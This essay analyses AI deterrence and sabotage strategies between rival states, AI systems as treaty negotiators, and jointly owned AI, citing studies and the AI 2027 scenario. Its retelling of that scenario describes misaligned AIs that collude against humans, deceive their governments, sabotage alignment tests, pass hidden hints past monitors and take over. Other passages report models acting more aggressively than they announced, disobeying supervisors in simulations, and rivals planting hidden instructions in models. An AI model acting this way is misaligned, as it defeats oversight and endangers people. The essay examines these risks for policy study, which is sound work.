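Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, do not think assurances can work. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They defend "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a strategy from *Superintelligence Strategy* in which each state threatens to disable any rival project that could lead to domination or loss of control.

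This strategy does not require B to trust A or to know whether A's AI will obey. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a powerful AI threatens B's survival whether A controls it or loses control of it. B therefore has a reason to stop the project in either case, whereas a promise of restraint from A would address only the threat from an AI that A controls. Knowing this, A should expect to lose its investment and decide not to start.

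B would begin with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt A's training data or make its chips fail more often and, if that was not enough, launch open cyberattacks on the cooling and power systems of A's data centres. The last steps would be missile strikes on the data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that A could not easily protect itself, because a large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

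Some proponents of a standoff in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects want states to agree on what each step of escalation means. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that could prove its data centre was running ordinary services would be less likely to lose it. These proponents intend the standoff to buy time for better verification and do not expect it to last for decades.

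Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter A, Hendrycks and Khoja report. They argue that A would lose the project whether it gave it up or B sabotaged it, so A might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that it would reveal its hostile intentions by continuing despite repeated sabotage. They also doubt that any state would continue in the face of such a response. The first part of their reply supports sabotage as a way to delay A and learn about its intentions, even if A isn't deterred.

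It is also unclear when B should act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line: a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and argue that a threat can deter without a precise one. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. But Amodei's account of AI systems already helping to build their successors suggests that full automation could arrive gradually. Delaney notes that a leader could exploit this by expanding in steps too small to provoke an attack.

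B would need a line to watch and enough time to act once it was crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to enforce an international moratorium, if necessary with airstrikes on data centres. That proposal assumes that states can detect a certain level of progress and that stopping a project there prevents AI smarter than humans. The same assumption matters for sabotage. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI research could accelerate out of control within days or weeks, too fast for a response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years.

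Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that B could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Suppose B watches 100 large training runs and one is a real bid for dominance. If B has a 90 percent chance of recognizing the real bid and mistakes 5 percent of the other runs for bids, about 85 percent of its alarms would be false. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, and that their strategy encourages states to reveal more. This is fair, but a state ready to sabotage its rivals will do more damage when it is wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also makes stability depend on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other.

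Sabotage could also affect how well A's AI obeys A. Delaney suggests China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, so that the United States could not trust the model with military work. In the earlier two-state example, a state that lost confidence in its own AI became more willing to pause. But if B does tamper with the training, it could create an AI that obeys nobody and endangers B too.

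Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that the strategy would work as its supporters expect. They are his personal judgements, but the strategy does depend on several uncertain steps all happening.

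### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Some Americans would object to reassuring China at all. If the United States limits what its AI can do, it gives up power it might need in a later crisis, and a flaw in an active shield could leave the country defenceless. China could also use the fear of war to demand more than respect for its sovereignty, a problem that Patell and Guest acknowledge is unsolved. People who think the survival of the free world depends on winning the race may see a decisive American advantage as the best available outcome. And if America's nuclear weapons already deter a Chinese attack, the United States would be giving up power without becoming safer.

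Patell and Guest reply that restraint benefits America itself, because a war with a state of similar strength would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. To support restraint, Americans need only accept that keeping the ability to destroy their rivals is not worth the risk of such a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

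Much of this dispute is about how likely a preventive attack is. Suppose, as before, that A would lose 20 from a war, and that it would lose 1 by adopting a package of restraint measures. If the package cuts the chance of war from 30 to 10 percent, it reduces A's expected loss from war by 4, so A is better off adopting it. If the chance falls only from 2 to 1 percent, the reduction is 0.2, which is less than A loses by adopting the package. Patell and Guest report that researchers disagree dramatically about the probability of a preventive attack, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who rate it highest. A government that valued domination for its own sake would reject the package at almost any probability, since the package would take away what it wanted most.

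A state can also discourage an attack without promising restraint. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the systems AI depends on more resilient, so that an attacker would achieve less. This should appeal to Americans who dislike concessions, because it would not slow their country's progress. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could convince a rival that their owner was preparing to seize control, and it might attack before the work was finished. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with assurances and restraint on both sides, which might make stronger defences look less like preparation for an attack.

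## AI systems that negotiate for rivals or serve both

Governments could ask AI systems to advise them on a treaty, bargain over its terms, or carry it out. A government that does this has to worry about its own AI's alignment as well as its rival's, because an AI that doesn't obey might agree to terms that serve its own goals.

### Two treaties in a fictional scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which their existing AIs design together.

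In the first ending, OpenBrain's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 both secretly pursue their own goals, and in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Each country's AI warns its military that the other is building terrifying weapons. An arms buildup follows, and in 2029 the AIs propose the treaty that ends it. Consensus-1 is supposed to help both countries flourish, and international monitors oversee its installation. But the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

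In the second ending, OpenBrain catches its AI lying, shuts it down and eventually builds an aligned one, Safer-4. China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese this in June 2028 and offer to prove it if they can see the model's weights. The warning is true, but the United States could make the same offer if it only wanted to steal the model, and China refuses. China does run some tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

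In July, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy treaty that seems to give both countries most of what they want. Consensus-1 will enforce the secret deal. Around 2030, a coup that the AIs have planned for years overthrows the Chinese government, and the United States effectively controls a new world government. States normally fear domination by a rival with an obedient AI, but here China is also defenceless because its own AI has betrayed it.

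The scenario is a forecast in story form, so it isn't evidence that AI systems would behave this way. Its treaties depend on several assumptions:

- The misaligned AIs have stable goals and can hide them from people and from the weaker AIs that monitor them.
- The AIs can exchange offers without leaving evidence that their governments would recognize.
- They can bind each other without trust. Here they do it by designing a successor together, along with chips that can run nothing else.
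- Both governments let the AIs steer the talks and design the enforcement.

Governments have the most control over the last assumption. The secret deal depends on people installing the chips, so it would fail if engineers who didn't rely on either AI could examine Consensus-1 and find its real purpose. But in the scenario the AIs are superhumanly persuasive, and each government fears falling behind if it stops to check.

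It may be more likely that only one country's AI is misaligned than that both are. Suppose each country's AI has an independent 90 percent chance of being aligned. There is then an 18 percent chance that exactly one is misaligned and a 1 percent chance that both are. A government that trusts its own AI might hope to benefit from its rival's failure instead of helping to prevent it. If both countries use similar training methods, however, their AIs are more likely to fail together.

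### How current models behave in dilemmas

Researchers have begun to test how models act when their interests partly conflict. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each structured as one of six simple games. In one story, a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. The study tested 15 models. In the main experiment, each model played both sides and chose once, without communicating.

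The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61 percent of the scenarios. The next table shows how often both sides cooperated in the two games that matter most for an AI race.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
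| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

A high score in the first column may not be good for the model's owner. Racing is the self-interested choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so an adviser that nearly always recommends restraint may be serving both countries instead of its owner. This would reassure a rival. In the trust dilemma, GPT-5.2 reached mutual restraint in less than a third of the scenarios, which could reflect doubt about the other side more than bad goals.

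Cobben and colleagues also added text to the prompts describing arrangements that might improve outcomes. Telling six of the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62 percent. Rival states would have to find a mediator they both trust. Other arrangements sometimes backfired. In the game of Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and the worst result is a collision. When the prompts described a binding contract, collisions rose from 6 to 38 percent, because models that expected the other side to give way often pressed on.

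### Simulated crises and real bargains

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

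Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At the middle levels of escalation, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. So if an AI chooses the steps when rivals try to build trust gradually, for example by reporting minor AI incidents first, its honesty in small matters may reveal little about what it will do in a crisis.

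GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and exploited it, until a deadline meant that restraint would lose the game. A pause with a fixed end date could create similar pressure. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but the evidence is thin. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each played only one game against a copy of itself. Mutual credibility was high in the Claude game, which reached the nuclear stage on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. It was also high in the GPT-5.2 game, but that game lasted 40 turns. It was not high in the Gemini game, which reached the nuclear stage on turn 1.

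The setting encouraged aggression too. Some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas two governments negotiating over AI could both gain from a deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* involved real bargaining, though over much smaller stakes. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, Anthropic ran four versions at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed it with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents made deals without human approval, and the employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the versions.

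VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part in the experiment and that the deals were worth over $4,000. Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45. People whose agents used Haiku, the weaker model, did not clearly notice the disadvantage. A government with a less capable AI might fear being at an unnoticed disadvantage in treaty talks, even if both AIs were perfectly obedient. It could refuse to let AI systems negotiate, or race to build a better negotiator.

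### Why these results transfer weakly

A model's choices in such experiments can depend on details that should not matter. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 25 of them about arms control. They varied which country the model advised and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases.

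ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest rate among the models, and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Both are Chinese, so an American negotiator could not predict much from a model's nationality. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

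The way researchers present a dilemma also changes the result. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of best outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91 percent of the time.

A government would also use an AI differently than the experiments did. It would give the AI detailed instructions and secret information, perhaps train it further, and have officials review its proposals over months of talks. It would probably use a newer model. Like other behavioral tests, the experiments can't rule out hidden goals such as those in *AI 2027*. They are more useful as warnings about particular failures, such as an adviser that never considers a concession.

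### One AI with two owners

Two states could jointly own one AI instead of having rival negotiators. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how a shared AI should balance its owners' interests. They worry that states that can't agree on what it should do will build separate AIs and race each other.

A policy is efficient if no change to it would help one owner without hurting the other. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when the owners agree about the facts, an efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their benefits, with weights that stay fixed. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights are not enough when the owners have different beliefs.

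In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. This efficient policy in effect includes a bet, which both like because each expects to win.

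The general rule is that at every step the AI chooses the action that maximizes

w_A × P_A × (A's expected benefit) + w_B × P_B × (B's expected benefit)

Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights. P_A is the probability that A's original beliefs assigned to everything the AI has observed so far, and P_B is the same for B. The AI judges each owner's expected benefit using that owner's beliefs. An owner whose beliefs predict events better therefore gains weight over time.

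Suppose states A and B own an AI that distributes a batch of new chips at the end of each of two years. As with the cake, each state values half a batch at 20 and a whole batch at 30, and the starting weights are equal. A thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a serious AI accident in any year, and B thinks the chance is 20 percent.

If an accident happens in the first year, the AI multiplies A's weight by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, so A has 80 percent of the total weight. Giving A the whole batch then scores 24 (80 percent of 30), while splitting it scores 20, so the AI gives A everything. The AI repeats the calculation after the second year.

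| What has happened | A's share of the weight | Who gets that year's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: an accident | 80% | A |
| Year 1: no accident | 20% | B |
| Year 2: accidents in both years | 94% | A |
| Year 2: an accident in one of the two years | 50% | Half each |
| Year 2: no accident in either year | 6% | B |

Before the first year, A and B each expect 24 from the first batch and 25.6 from the second, or 49.6 in total. An AI that always split the chips evenly would give each of them 40. But the two forecasts can't both be right. If the true chance of an accident is 50 percent, each state gets only 32.5 on average, less than the 40 from an even split.

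### Whether the loser would keep the deal

After one accident, B has received nothing. If it still believes its forecast, it expects 16 from the second year and will leave if it can get more alone. After a second accident, the AI again gives B nothing, so B would prefer almost any alternative. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the bargain depends on the owners remaining willing to uphold it once its implicit bets are settled. Each state can foresee this commitment problem before signing.

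The states could reduce the temptation to leave by guaranteeing the loser a quarter of every batch. If a quarter is worth 11 and three quarters are worth 26, each state expects about 46.5 at the start. That is still better than an even split, and the loser would always give up something by leaving.

They could also make leaving impossible by giving the AI control of both countries' chips, as in *AI 2027*. But after two accidents, B would be at the mercy of an AI that gives B's interests a weight of 6 percent, which is close to being dominated by A.

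The owners can also influence the events that settle the bet. A gains weight after every accident, so A has a reason to cause accidents and B has a reason to hide them. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which owners keep some active control after creating the AI. They also assume that each owner knows the other's beliefs, although rival states often have reasons to misrepresent theirs.

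A shared AI would remove one cause of racing. If both states rely on the same system, neither can think its own AI is safer than its rival's, so the saviour premium disappears. But if the shared AI is misaligned, neither state has a separate one to use against it.

### What each side would have to verify

If B's AI negotiates for B, A has to know that the AI has B's approval and reports A's offers accurately. The two leaders can check this by comparing the terms in person. That would expose a promise that B's government never approved, but not a hidden purpose in an enforcement system that neither government understands. Such a purpose is harder to hide in a treaty that people can read and enforce themselves.

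A also has to check its own AI negotiator. It can record every message the negotiator sends and have people and other AI systems look for side deals. This might not be enough against a very capable AI. *AI 2027* suggests that DeepCent-2 could make its offer through hints in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand but people would not.

With a shared AI, each state would need to know that both countries run the same weights, that the AI adjusts its priorities by the agreed rule, and that neither owner can secretly change its instructions. Recorded hashes and repeated computations could help confirm that the weights match, but they would not show what goals the AI has. In *AI 2027*, installing Consensus-1 is disastrous even though monitors could correctly confirm that both countries had done so.

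*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no existing method for checking whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that escalate a conflict catastrophically. It describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

Joint ownership would let both states examine a shared AI's weights, each with its own experts and tools, whereas China would not show DeepCent-2's weights to the Americans. The states would have to run their tests on computers that the AI had never controlled. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese tested DeepCent-2 in data centres where it may already have been in charge of security, so even a perfect score could not settle the dispute over its alignment.
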